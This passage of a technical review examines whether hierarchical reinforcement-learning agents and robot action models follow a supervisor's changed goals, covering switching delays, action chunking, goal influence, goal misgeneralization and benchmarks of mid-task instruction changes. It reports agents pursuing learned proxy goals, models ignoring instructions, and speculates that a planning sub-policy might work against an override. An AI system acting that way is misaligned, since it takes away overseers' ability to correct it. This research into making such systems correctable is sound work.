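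Bortkiewicz and colleagues also measured how soon the agents switched after a random event, over 500 episodes for each of five trained models. In NoisyDrawbridge, many switches came within 100 steps of the bridge starting to open. The bridge takes 63 steps to open far enough for the ship, so switching immediately would have been of little use. In NoisyPlatforms the delays varied more, probably because a frozen platform doesn't always require a new plan straight away. Even an agent that checks at every step switches only when the condition it tests for is met.

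If the supervisor's goal enters as the proposal, the choice of test can determine whether the override takes effect. EAT(Q) would reject "return to the dock" if the robot assigned a higher value to fetching, while EAT(geom) would accept it because the dock lies in the opposite direction. To make an override dependable, the designer would have to let it skip the comparison.

The same researchers argue that designers should change how the high-level policy discounts later rewards. Hierarchical methods usually discount by the number of high-level decisions, so a penalty n decisions away has weight γⁿ. A policy that controls how long its decisions last can shrink the penalty's weight by making more, shorter decisions before it. With γ = 0.97, a penalty 100 steps away has weight 0.97 if one decision covers all 100 steps, 0.54 with 20 decisions of 5 steps each, and 0.05 with 100 decisions of one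 step each.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues discount by elapsed time instead, as the SMDP form of Q-learning does. The penalty then has the same weight however the policy divides up the period. They consider this a precondition for early termination, but it had no consistent effect on success when it was the only change they made to HiTS, so early switching probably accounts for most of the gains in the table.

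### The supervisor's reaction time

All these delays begin only after the supervisor acts. Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020) also modeled the supervisor's reaction delay in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*. They trained a simulated car under an expert who took over before a likely crash or lane departure. In one sequence of seven simulator images, the car is already out of its lane in the first image, but the expert doesn't intervene until the fourth. In their model, the expert's decision at time t depends on the state and action k* steps earlier, where k* is the unknown reaction delay.

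A late correction is also a poor training example, because the record contains several bad actions before it. Bi and colleagues go back to an earlier action in the record that was still acceptable and replace the actions after it with a gradual transition to the expert's correction.

They also split the policy in two. The upper level predicts a subgoal that the car should reach k steps later, and the lower level chooses the steering and braking. The expert's delay affects the next few actions, but the car will often be back on the intended path a second or so later. A subgoal set that far ahead is therefore less affected by the delay.

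The researchers tried subgoals between 0.25 and 3.75 seconds ahead, and 1.25 seconds worked best. The policy behaved much like one without a hierarchy when subgoals were very close, and the lower level could not learn to follow them accurately when they were far ahead. The car drove longest without a takeover when the researchers combined subgoals with the rewritten records. Their demonstration on a physical model truck used a policy without a hierarchy, so the evidence for subgoals comes only from simulation.

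These methods help a car learn from late corrections, but they don't make the corrections arrive sooner. At the simulated car's speed of 50 kilometres an hour, it travels 14 metres during a one-second delay. If the warehouse supervisor also takes a second to react, the robot covers 1.5 metres before she has entered anything, which is as far as it travels during the average wait for a new goal. Her reaction time also delays any stop she triggers by hand, and the gate's 3 centimetres don't include that delay because they are measured from the moment the stop signal arrives.

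### Robots that commit to a block of actions

Many current robots have another source of delay below the level that sets goals. Their action models output a chunk, which is a sequence of future actions computed from one observation. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes the usual scheme, in which the policy produces H actions, the robot executes the first s, and the policy then produces a new chunk. *SmolVLA* (2025) points out that the robot runs open-loop between observations. New camera images and new instructions to the action model therefore don't affect the robot's movements until the model computes another chunk.

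Computing a chunk also takes time. This inference delay, d, is the number of time steps between the observation and the moment the new chunk is ready. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), the computation takes 80 milliseconds on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, which would be 4 steps at 50 commands a second. In synchronous execution, the robot stands idle while the model computes. In asynchronous execution, it keeps carrying out the old chunk, so the first d actions after each new observation still come from that chunk, as *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) explains.

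Suppose the warehouse robot works asynchronously and executes 25 actions, or half a second of movement, from each chunk. If a new goal arrives just after an observation, it takes 25 steps to reach the next observation and 4 more to compute the new actions. This worst-case delay is 0.58 seconds, in which the robot travels 0.87 metres. The average delay is 0.33 seconds, or about half a metre. If the goal must first wait for a high-level decision, made every 2 seconds, the total delay averages 1.33 seconds (2 metres) and can reach 2.58 seconds (3.9 metres). Writing the goal straight into the action model's input would avoid the wait for the high-level decision, but the delay from observation and computation would remain.

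Much recent work on chunking is meant to smooth the transition between chunks, because an abrupt change can require violent acceleration. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* does this by giving the model the next few actions of the old chunk as the fixed beginning of the new one. After an override, the first movements in the new chunk would therefore still belong to the old goal. *VLASH* (2025) estimates where the robot will be when the new chunk takes effect and computes the chunk for that position. This corrects for the robot's own movement, but not for a person who steps into its path after the observation.

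*FASTER* (2026) criticises earlier real-time methods for focusing on smoothness and often overlooking how quickly a robot reacts. For an override, reaction time matters more than smoothness. The software could discard the rest of the old chunk as soon as the goal changes, but the robot would then need something safe to do for the 80 milliseconds until the new chunk is ready.

Chunking adds nothing to the gate's delay if the gate is between the action queue and the motors. In the asynchronous design of *SmolVLA*, software on the robot takes actions from a queue one at a time, while the policy may run on a remote server. A gate placed after the queue can block the next action. If the gate were on the server, it could only inspect chunks before sending them, so the robot would still carry out the actions already in its queue after the supervisor pressed stop.

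## What do sub-policies learn to pursue, and can they stop responding to goals?

Even when a new goal reaches the sub-policy immediately, the robot changes course only if the sub-policy has learned to act differently under that goal. That depends largely on how the sub-policy was rewarded in training. It may have been rewarded for following goals, for finishing a subtask a designer specified, for the success of the whole task, or only for behaving in a recognisable way.

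### What the training signal rewards

Dayan and Hinton's "reward hiding", which rewards a sub-manager for obeying even a poor command, is the rule most favourable to a supervisor. A sub-manager that misses its subgoal gets no reward, even if it happens to achieve the manager's own goal. The lower levels can therefore become competent before the whole system has ever succeeded. In their method, a higher level also learns from a move only if every level below did as instructed, so that failures of execution don't distort its estimates.

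A sub-policy trained this way earns nothing for delivering a box while its goal is "return to the dock", so its training gives it no reason to continue the old task. This training is inefficient because each sub-manager has to learn every command it might receive, including useless ones. Dayan and Hinton expected the design to suit environments in which the set tasks can change, and an override is one such change. But reward hiding teaches obedience only in the situations that training covers. If "return to the dock" came up only when the gripper was empty, the sub-policy has not practised docking while holding a box.

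In Vezhnevets and colleagues' network, the Worker receives both the game's own reward and a reward for following the goal, and the two can conflict. Suppose the goal is "return to the dock". Continuing the fetch would earn 0.9 in task reward and nothing for following the goal, while docking would earn 1 for following the goal and no task reward. The Worker would then earn more by docking only if the weight on the goal reward were above 0.9. With a lower weight, training on such conflicts would teach it to disobey.

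Other methods give each sub-policy a pseudo-reward for its own subtask. In MAXQ, which Thomas Dietterich published in 2000, a sub-policy maximises the ordinary reward it collects during the subtask plus a pseudo-reward that depends on the state in which the subtask ends. The result can be optimal in two senses. It is recursively optimal if each sub-policy is the best one for its own subtask, given the sub-policies below it. It is hierarchically optimal if the whole system earns as much as the hierarchy allows, even if some sub-policies are not the best ones for their own subtasks.

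Suppose the robot must leave a storeroom and then drive to the sorting bay. The near door is 4 seconds away, and the bay is 10 seconds beyond it. The far door is 6 seconds away, but the bay is only 5 seconds beyond it. A recursively optimal sub-policy for "leave the storeroom" uses the near door, so the trip takes 14 seconds. A hierarchically optimal one uses the far door, so the trip takes 11. Now the supervisor changes the next goal to the dock, which is just outside the near door. The recursively optimal sub-policy already uses the near door, but the hierarchically optimal one still heads for the far door because its training took account of what usually came next. Recursive optimality adds 3 seconds to each delivery to the bay in this example, but the effect of the subtask doesn't depend on the goal that follows.

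Option-critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in 2017, needs no subgoals at all. It trains every sub-policy and every termination condition on the return of the whole task. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2021), in *Safe option-critic*, set out its updates. A sub-policy becomes more likely to take an action the higher the action's value is under option w:

Q(s, w, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′, w)

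U(s′, w) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, w) + β(s′) V(s′)

P is the probability of each next state s′, and β(s′) is the probability that the option ends there. Q(s′, w) is the value of continuing the option, and V(s′) is the value of choosing again. An action therefore gets credit for all the reward the agent can expect afterwards, including reward that other options will collect. The formula contains no goal. The supervisor can select option 3, but option 3 is whatever behaviour helped with the task, and there may be no option that leads to the dock. Vezhnevets and colleagues avoided training their own network this way because the Manager's goals would have become internal variables without meaning.

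Jain and colleagues changed the objective to make the options safer:

J = E[ Q(s₀, w₀) + ψ C(s₀, w₀) ], with C = −E[δ²]

Here s₀ and w₀ are the starting state and option, ψ sets the weight of the penalty, and δ is the gap between the value the agent predicted and the value it estimates after one more step. Outcomes are hard to predict in states where δ varies widely, so the options learn to avoid those states. The tests included three Atari games and a four-room grid with slippery squares whose reward varied at random. The method reduced the variance of the return. Its definition of safety covers only this variability, so people in the yard would affect the training only if they had made the robot's reward erratic. The penalty doesn't appear in the update for the termination condition, so the options don't learn to end any sooner in a risky state.

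In unsupervised skill discovery, there is no task reward during training. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes one such method, by Eysenbach and others. The sub-policy receives a random skill label, and a second network, the discriminator, tries to predict the label from the states that the agent reaches. The easier the label is to predict, the higher the sub-policy's reward. Changing the label will therefore usually change the behaviour. But no one chose which behaviour each label produces. One skill might circle on the spot and another might follow the north wall, and the supervisor would have to watch them all to find out whether any ends at the dock.

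### Why options collapse

Options that a system learns end to end tend to collapse, as Vezhnevets and colleagues note, into either switching at every step or one option for the whole task. The termination update in option-critic helps to explain the constant switching. It adjusts the termination condition according to the advantage

A(s′, w) = Q(s′, w) − V(s′)

and makes termination more likely where A is negative, meaning that continuing is worth less than choosing again. If the high-level policy always picks the option with the highest value, V(s′) equals that highest value, so A can never be positive.

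Suppose the values in some state are 0.70 for "sort", 0.68 for "fetch" and 0.65 for "dock". The advantages are then 0, −0.02 and −0.05. The update makes "fetch" and "dock" more likely to end there and doesn't change "sort". Nothing makes any option less likely to end. The estimates fluctuate during training, so each option has a value below the highest at some point, and its termination probability rises again. The other form of collapse probably comes from all the options having the same objective. An option that has a higher value early on is chosen more often, so it gets more training and its lead grows.

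In 2018, Harb, Bacon and colleagues proposed a deliberation cost, which penalizes the agent for each switch. The update adds this penalty to A. With a penalty of 0.03, the figures in the example become 0.03, 0.01 and −0.02, so only "dock" becomes more likely to end, and the other two less likely. The termination critic, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains each option's termination condition without using the task reward, so that the option ends in a small, predictable set of states.

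Both kinds of collapse matter to a supervisor. If the robot switches options at every step, a new choice takes effect immediately, but the supervisor can predict very little about the robot's behavior from an option's name. If one option does everything, the supervisor has no useful alternative to select. The deliberation cost makes options last longer, which also lengthens the wait for the next decision. The termination critic seems more helpful for oversight, because a person can at least learn where each option tends to end.

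### Freezing the lower level

Kobayashi and colleagues at Google found a different way to avoid collapse. In their method, internal RL, the upper level acts on the activations of a pretrained network. They first trained the network to predict the next action in recordings of agents that visited coloured squares in a set order. The recordings didn't label the subgoals. The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one, the metacontroller, to adjust its activations halfway through:

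e ← e + Ue

where e is the vector of activations and U is a matrix that the metacontroller computes from a short code z. A gate β between 0 and 1 blends each newly proposed code with the old one, much as the sub-policy does with commands in TEMPLE. During this stage, the metacontroller could see the whole recording, including the future. In the last stage, a policy that saw only the past learned to choose the codes by reinforcement learning. It received a reward of 1 if the agent visited the whole sequence correctly and 0 otherwise.

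The gate stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped to nearly 1 when the subgoal changed, although the researchers had not trained it to switch rarely. The final grid task was a sequence of 12 colours, twice as long as any in the recordings. An agent that sampled one action at a time from the pretrained network would complete it about once in a million attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the task, but internal RL reached a high success rate.

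When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the two networks jointly instead, the gate usually switched only once, at the very beginning, and success in the final stage stayed close to zero. In the version with a simulated four-legged robot, joint training failed even when it started from the pretrained weights, so the lower network had to be both pretrained and kept fixed. Because the metacontroller has access to the future during training, a single code at the start can probably contain the plan for the whole run. Such a gate would block a goal that a supervisor entered later.

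Another test in the paper comes close to a goal override. The researchers took codes that had been active when the four-legged robot happened to reach a particular colour, and forced the network to use them in new situations. Forcing a "go to blue" code at step 30, sometimes while the robot was heading elsewhere, raised the rate at which it reached blue from 23% to 36%. For a move between two colours that never followed each other in the training data, forcing the right code raised the success rate from 10% to 24%.

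The new code clearly had an effect, but the robot still missed blue in 64% of runs. The test was demanding because the recordings hardly ever showed an agent turning back and the codes came from noisy random runs. It also bypassed the learned gate, so it shows how the lower network responds to a new goal but not whether the gate would have accepted that goal.

### A sub-policy that ignores its goal

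If the supervisor enters "return to the dock" and the warehouse robot keeps driving into the yard, its sub-policy may be ignoring the goal, following something that usually accompanied the goal in training, or planning for an objective of its own. These faults look alike, but each requires different evidence to diagnose and a different remedy.

Goal influence measures how much the goal matters to the choice of action. It is the mutual information between goal and action in a given state, or how much the action reveals about the goal:

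I(A; G | S = s) = Σ p(g) Σ π(a | s, g) log₂ [ π(a | s, g) / π(a | s) ]

The outer sum is over the goals g and the inner sum is over the actions a. The term π(a | s) is the probability of the action averaged over the goals, which Strouse and colleagues describe as the agent's habit when it doesn't know the goal. They used the measure to train agents that reveal their goals to a partner or hide them from a rival. They estimated it by comparing the two sets of probabilities at each step and averaging over many episodes.

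At a fork in the warehouse, the left path leads to the dock and the right path to the yard. If both goals are equally likely, a perfectly responsive robot has a goal influence of 1 bit. A robot that turns left 90% of the time under "dock" and 10% of the time under "fetch" has 0.53 bits, and one that does so 60% and 40% of the time has only 0.03. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that the Manager's goal always influences the policy. Their argument would still hold for a Worker that turned left 50.1% of the time under "dock" and 49.9% under "fetch", but the goal's influence would be about three millionths of a bit.

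A high figure doesn't prove obedience. A robot that turns right 90% of the time under "dock" and left 90% of the time under "fetch" also scores 0.53 bits. A weak influence can add up if the robot faces the same choice repeatedly, so it may show up as a slow response rather than none. If the robot takes 50 steps to the left or right, with a 60% chance of left each time, it ends up on average 10 steps to the left of where it started. With a 90% chance, it ends up 40 steps to the left.

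The measure also depends on the state. Strouse and colleagues separately define I(S; G), which measures how much the agent's states reveal about the goal. The robot could have a high I(S; G) even if the goal affected its actions only at the fork. Once in the yard corridor, it might follow the corridor regardless of its goal. Anyone watching whole trips would conclude that it obeys its goals, but a supervisor who changed the goal in the corridor would see no effect. Skills that a discriminator can tell apart by their states could have the same weakness.

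Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain how robot data can produce a policy that doesn't need its instructions. Goal influence has an upper limit:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here ℓ is the instruction, a the action, v the camera view and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. If each view in the training data appears with only one instruction, H(ℓ | v) is zero and so is the instruction's influence on the action. The robot can then learn the right actions from the images alone. In the warehouse, this would happen if the robot had been in the yard during training only when its goal was "fetch".

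To test the idea, Lian and colleagues trained action models without any instructions and compared them with ordinary ones on simulated tasks.

| Test set | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

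In LIBERO Goal, several tasks share the same scene, such as putting a bowl in the drawer or on the stove, so the instruction was necessary and the ordinary model must have used it. The other rows show only that a model could do well without instructions, not that the ordinary model ignored them. *LA4VLA* (2026) gives more direct evidence, with a robot policy that appeared to follow instructions almost perfectly until the image suggested a different movement.

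Because of this limit, a test of an override has to keep the robot in the same state and vary only the goal. In the training data, each state may always appear with the same goal, in which case the goal's measured influence is zero no matter how the network would respond to a different one.

As a remedy, Lian and colleagues reward the model for producing features that make the instruction easier to guess than it is from the image alone. This resembles skill discovery, except that people chose the labels and their meanings. The method raised average success on a set of unfamiliar simulated scenes from 55.2% to 66.5%. The order of training may also matter. *APT* (2026) reports that an action module with random initial weights learns the visual shortcut when it trains jointly with the vision-language model, and that training in two stages reduces the problem. This fits what Kobayashi and colleagues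 found about joint training, although the methods are quite different.

### A sub-policy that follows a correlate of its goal

A robot can go to the wrong place even when goal influence is high. Suppose the dock was at the east end of the building throughout training. The sub-policy might have learned to drive east when given the goal "return to the dock". The robot would appear to obey in every test in that building until someone moved the dock or the robot started east of it.

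This is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In the video game *CoinRun*, an agent starts at the left of each level and avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, as skilfully as before.

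Such an agent can run into a coin that happens to lie on its way, so how often it gets the coin is a poor guide to what it has learned. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Tests of overrides need the same kind of comparison, because a robot may sometimes end up at the new goal without having responded to it. Kobayashi and colleagues' 36%, for example, has to be compared with the 23% without intervention.

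More varied training reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another team varied the coin's position within the last 20% of each level, and the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere in the level.

However, a small amount of variety isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a correlated proxy goal call for different behaviour. In two of their three maze games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough.

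They also proved that rare exceptions may fail to correct a policy. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that always follows the proxy has an average return at most α below the best possible, because it does as well as any other policy in the remaining levels. If training stops once the policy is within ε of the best possible average, it may settle on the policy that follows the proxy whenever α is no larger than ε. For example, if the goal changes halfway through one training run in a thousand, ignoring every change lowers the average return by at most 0.001.

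Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained on the levels with the highest regret, which is the best possible return minus the current policy's return. A policy that follows the proxy has high regret exactly where the two goals diverge, so training uses those levels more often. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner of the maze, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when α was 1%. The most advanced method, given exact values for the best possible return, worked in all three games at every non-zero α tested, down to one level in 100,000. With estimated values, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. If no training level separated the goals, the method could succeed only by editing levels until some did. So training can give rare overrides more weight, but only if it includes some or can generate them.

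Retraining may not remove an old goal either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, then retrained most of them on another. They offered each agent 276 pairs of objects 100 times each and recorded which object it reached first. After the second stage, agents were still drawn to features of the first goal, even those that were not part of the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. In such cases, reversing the training order could change the agent's preferences considerably.

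These agents had a single policy, and the reward, not an input, set their intended goal. A sub-policy's pseudo-reward is ambiguous in the same way about what it is meant to teach, so the findings probably apply to sub-policies too. If they do, a robot that fetched boxes for most of its training and then learned to dock may still pursue boxes, and a test in the familiar building might not reveal this.

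### A sub-policy that plans for an objective of its own

These results don't show that the agents had secret aims, because a simple rule like "keep moving right" is enough to produce the behaviour in *CoinRun*. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a model learns to carry out an optimisation process of its own, which could have a different objective from the designer's.

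One of their experiments fits the simple rule fairly well. The agent consisted of an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated values during training. The critic gave the highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, and adding a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases in which it got there, leaving the positions the critic rated highest. The actor and critic had learned different correlates of the reward, and a planner using the critic's values would have stayed at the wall.

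Langosco and colleagues also tested a formal criterion for goal-directed behaviour, which compares how likely a path is if the agent is trying to reach some square with how likely it is under a mechanical policy without a goal. For a path to the goal's former location, the probability that the agent was goal-directed was 0.9999. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved, it was 0.0674. The criterion therefore distinguishes competent pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence. But it is based only on the path, so a fixed habit that always leads to one square would also count as goal-directed.

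Consistent preferences do not prove planning either. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent and used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose in held-out pairs. They correctly predicted the more frequent choice for 89.73% of the pairs. The agents' behaviour outside training was therefore consistent, but a network that reacts more strongly to crosses than to rings would be just as consistent without looking ahead.

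Stronger evidence would show the sub-policy predicting the results of different actions and choosing between them by some objective. It would have to come from examining the inside of the network, or from tests that block the usual route. Reinforcement learning can produce such planning. Kobayashi and colleagues cite two analyses that found multi-step planning routines in networks trained on the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*. However, those networks were planning only to solve the puzzle they had trained on.

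Kobayashi and colleagues used probes to decode the current subgoal from their frozen network's activations, with about 50% accuracy in the middle layers. The network had learned to infer what the recorded agents were heading for because this helped it predict their actions. A network can encode a goal in its activations without having that goal as its own objective.

The distinction affects what a supervisor should expect after an override. A robot with a habit of driving east will keep pushing against a closed gate, whereas one that plans for its own objective could look for another way round and might have an incentive to work against the override.

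## Do learned sub-policies follow a person's changed goal?

The direct way to check whether a sub-policy follows a changed goal is to put the robot in the same state twice, with a different goal each time, and compare its actions. At the entrance to the yard, the warehouse robot should drive in if its goal is "fetch a box from the yard" and turn round if its goal is "return to the dock". An ordinary fetch that starts at the dock is a much weaker test, because the robot may drive to the yard in response to the scene alone.

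Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ReSteer*, turned this comparison into a measurement for action models that take instructions in words. Let Pⱼ(s) be the probability that the robot completes task j if it starts in state s with the instruction for task j. For two tasks i and j, they define

coverage = (number of states where both Pᵢ(s) and Pⱼ(s) reach α) / (number of states where at least one of them does)

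where α is a chosen success threshold. Suppose the warehouse robot can reliably complete at least one of fetching and docking from 80 sampled states, but can do whichever it is told from only 20 of them. Its coverage is then 0.25.

The experiments used a simpler score, the average success rate after a change of instruction. In LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that share one scene, a robot started one task and then, at sampled moments, received the instruction for each of the other tasks. Every combination was run 10 times. All three action models had success rates above 90% in ordinary runs, but after a change of instruction the average was 25% for OpenVLA-OFT, 30% for MolmoAct and 40% for π0.5. Early changes could still succeed, but the success rate fell as the first task progressed.

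A robot could follow the new instruction and still get a low score. The models were trained on each task from its usual starting position, and seldom from halfway through another task. A robot that already holds a bowl might turn to the drawer as instructed, then fail to open it because its gripper is full. So it helps to record where the robot went as well as whether it finished the task.

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to how people collect robot data. Each demonstration has one instruction throughout, so the training data never pairs the same state with two instructions. They measured goal influence in each state, with the instruction as the goal, and found that this influence correlated strongly with success after the instruction changed. They then generated movements that lead from the middle of one task into another, focusing on states where the instruction had the least influence.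 Training on these movements raised the score by about 10 percentage points in simulation and made a real kitchen robot 2.2 times as successful at switching tasks.

### Instructions that contradict the scene

Action models can sometimes succeed at familiar tasks without an instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction at run time from models that had been trained with instructions. Average success on four groups of LIBERO tasks fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0.5's predecessor, π0. Lian and colleagues had trained separate models without instructions, which showed only that the scenes contained enough information to succeed without them. The new results show that models trained with instructions also use that information, though to very different degrees.

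*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports similar behaviour with meaningless input. The experimenters replaced an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with a string of random letters, and the robot made nearly the same movements as before. When they took the salad dressing away, the robot grasped at the empty spot.

A robot that falls back on a habit when it has no usable instruction might still obey a clear instruction that conflicts with the habit. To test this, Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 new tasks in familiar scenes. Each task is feasible but differs from the one the robot learned in that scene.

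| Action model | Touched the named object | Completed the instruction | Completed the trained task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The last column is the clearest evidence that these models ignored instructions, because clumsiness alone doesn't explain why a robot would complete the old task. The rates varied widely between groups of tasks. π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of runs when that object had only been part of the background in training, but in 6.0% of runs in another group. When the researchers removed the object that the robot had learned to handle from the first group's tasks and kept the same instructions, average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%. The familiar object had therefore been drawing the robots away from tasks they could do.

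On a real arm, Fang and colleagues gave the π0.5 model 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one demonstration for each of the other two. The gripper touched the left cup in 20% of trials when asked for it, and the right cup in 30%. More demonstrations helped some tasks more than others. With two demonstrations of putting a cup in a basket, success at that task rose from 0 to 8 out of 10, while success with the right-hand cup rose only from 0 to 2.

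They also found a way to strengthen the instruction without more demonstrations:

a = a₀ + ω (a₁ − a₀)

Here a₁ is the action the model produces with the instruction, a₀ is the action it produces from the scene alone, and ω is a number above 1 that amplifies the difference between them. In the better of two versions, with ω = 1.5, the correction raised the share of runs in which π0.5 completed the instruction from 13.2% to 21.7%, and lowered the share in which it completed the trained task from 60.9% to 36.2%. The correction has no effect when a₁ and a₀ are equal.

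Instructions do have some effect on these models. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recombined colours and positions in a coffee-making task, and the models' choices consistently differed from the 50% expected from guessing. But in one kind of failure, the word "red" triggered a learned downward movement regardless of where the red object was, so a model that fails this way has high goal influence but still goes to the wrong place.

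*ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) covers instructions that the robot can't sensibly carry out, such as those that refer to something not in the scene. It checks whether the robot holds back, which is the right response, or substitutes a familiar object. A supervisor could cause this kind of conflict by entering the name of a dock that the robot can't see.

### Changing the goal halfway

People usually override a robot after it has started on something else. *SwitchVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the instruction partway through simulated tasks, using nine pairs of tasks with 12 trials each. π0 succeeded in 92.3% of trials when the instruction stayed the same. Its success rate was 40.7% when the instruction changed before the gripper touched anything, 8.3% when it changed while the gripper was in contact with an object, and 10.2% when it changed after the gripper had acted.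 OpenVLA-OFT gave much the same results.

When the instruction changed after contact, the robot had to deal properly with the first task, for instance by putting a held object back, before completing the second. Neither π0 nor OpenVLA-OFT was trained to do this, so the drop to about 41% when the instruction changed before contact is probably a better guide to whether they followed the new instruction.

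Li and colleagues' own model, SwitchVLA, did learn to deal with the first task. They labelled the moments of contact in existing demonstrations and trained the model to choose between continuing, backing out and moving on. When the instruction didn't match the demonstration, they trained it on the recorded actions in reverse if the gripper was touching an object, and otherwise on a direct movement to the new task's usual starting position. SwitchVLA succeeded in 93.5% of early changes, 50.9% of changes during contact and 68.7% of late ones. On a real robot it completed 95.6% of single changes, but only 54.2% of sequences of five changes.

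*DeRail* (2026) tested five policies on more finely graded changes. In its LIBERO test, each policy began one task and received a new instruction after a fixed number of steps. In its CALVIN test, each run started from a saved simulator state with the arm already partway to a block or a button, and the policy received only the new instruction.

| Policy | LIBERO, change at step 10 | LIBERO, change at step 25 | CALVIN, early | CALVIN, middle | CALVIN, late |
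|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 12.2% | 11.3% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 72.2% | 13.3% | 22.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 34.4% | 23.3% | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 58.9% | 25.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

The best policies followed most early goal changes in LIBERO, but all of them did much worse with later ones. This is a problem for a supervisor, who may not see a reason to step in until the robot is already close to the wrong target.

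Command delay doesn't explain these failures. When the goal changed in the LIBERO runs, the researchers discarded the rest of the old action chunk and cleared any stored context. In the CALVIN runs, the policy had no old instruction to remember, so if the arm carried on towards the nearest block, the cause must have been what the policy saw. Some of these failures may still reflect a lack of skill, because the policies had learned from only 50 demonstrations per task, none of which included a change of direction.

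Sometimes a robot only partly followed the new goal. In one real-world run, after the instruction changed from the red block to the blue one, the arm didn't move far enough towards the blue block and closed its gripper on nothing. In some states, four different instructions produced almost identical proposed actions. Inside π0.5, the differences between tasks persisted through the part of the network that processes language but became much weaker in the part that produces actions. Evidence that the network has registered a new goal therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot will act on it.

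The researchers also trained a policy on the instruction "remain still" and gave it that instruction mid-task. It often kept moving, especially when the gripper was already near an object. A "remain still" goal is therefore a poor substitute for an action gate.

To counter the pull of the old task, *DeRail* compares the actions that the same policy proposes under the two instructions. The simplest version is

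a = a_new + w (a_new − a_old)

with w = 0.6. Suppose the blue block is to the right and the red one to the left. Under "red" the policy moves 3 millimetres to the left, and under "blue" it still moves 1 millimetre to the left. The correction adds 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 millimetres to the right, so the arm moves 0.2 millimetres to the right. The policy's response to "blue" was too weak to reverse the movement, but it had the right sign.

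With this correction, π0's success rate in the middle CALVIN range rose from 6.7% to 35.4%. A fuller version, which also steers away from any other task whose usual path is nearby, reached 45.4%. On a real arm, it raised successes from 22 to 52 out of 80 trials, but the override still failed in more than a third of them. The fuller version also needs recorded paths for every task that might interfere.

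### A person in place of the high-level policy

Robots follow people much better when the person gives short commands and can keep correcting the robot. *Yell At Your Robot* (2024) was an early system of this kind. Training on spoken corrections raised its success rate by 20% over the original policy on three long two-armed tasks. Even with a person correcting the robot live, performance was far from perfect and not much better than with the improved high-level policy alone. The paper attributes this to the low-level policy, which has to respond to many distinct commands.

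*RT-H* (2024) added a layer between the task and the actions. The model first predicts a phrase that describes the next movement, then computes the action from that phrase, the camera image and the task description. A person can correct the phrase while the robot works. Because the task description remains an input, an old task could still affect the movement after the correction.

In Shi, Ichter and colleagues' *Hi Robot* (2025), a vision-language model turns requests into short commands such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", and a π0 action model carries them out. The vision-language model chooses a new command every second, or immediately when a person speaks. To train it, the researchers had another model generate remarks that could have led to recorded robot skills. The robot could then respond to "that's not trash" by putting a bowl back down, and return to its earlier task when the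 user signalled that it could.

Shi and colleagues tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. The evaluator didn't know which method was running. Hi Robot chose commands that fitted the request and the scene far more often than the same system with GPT-4o as its upper model. An action model with no upper level didn't react to corrections during a task. Even after training on the invented remarks, it often went back to clearing everything from the table.

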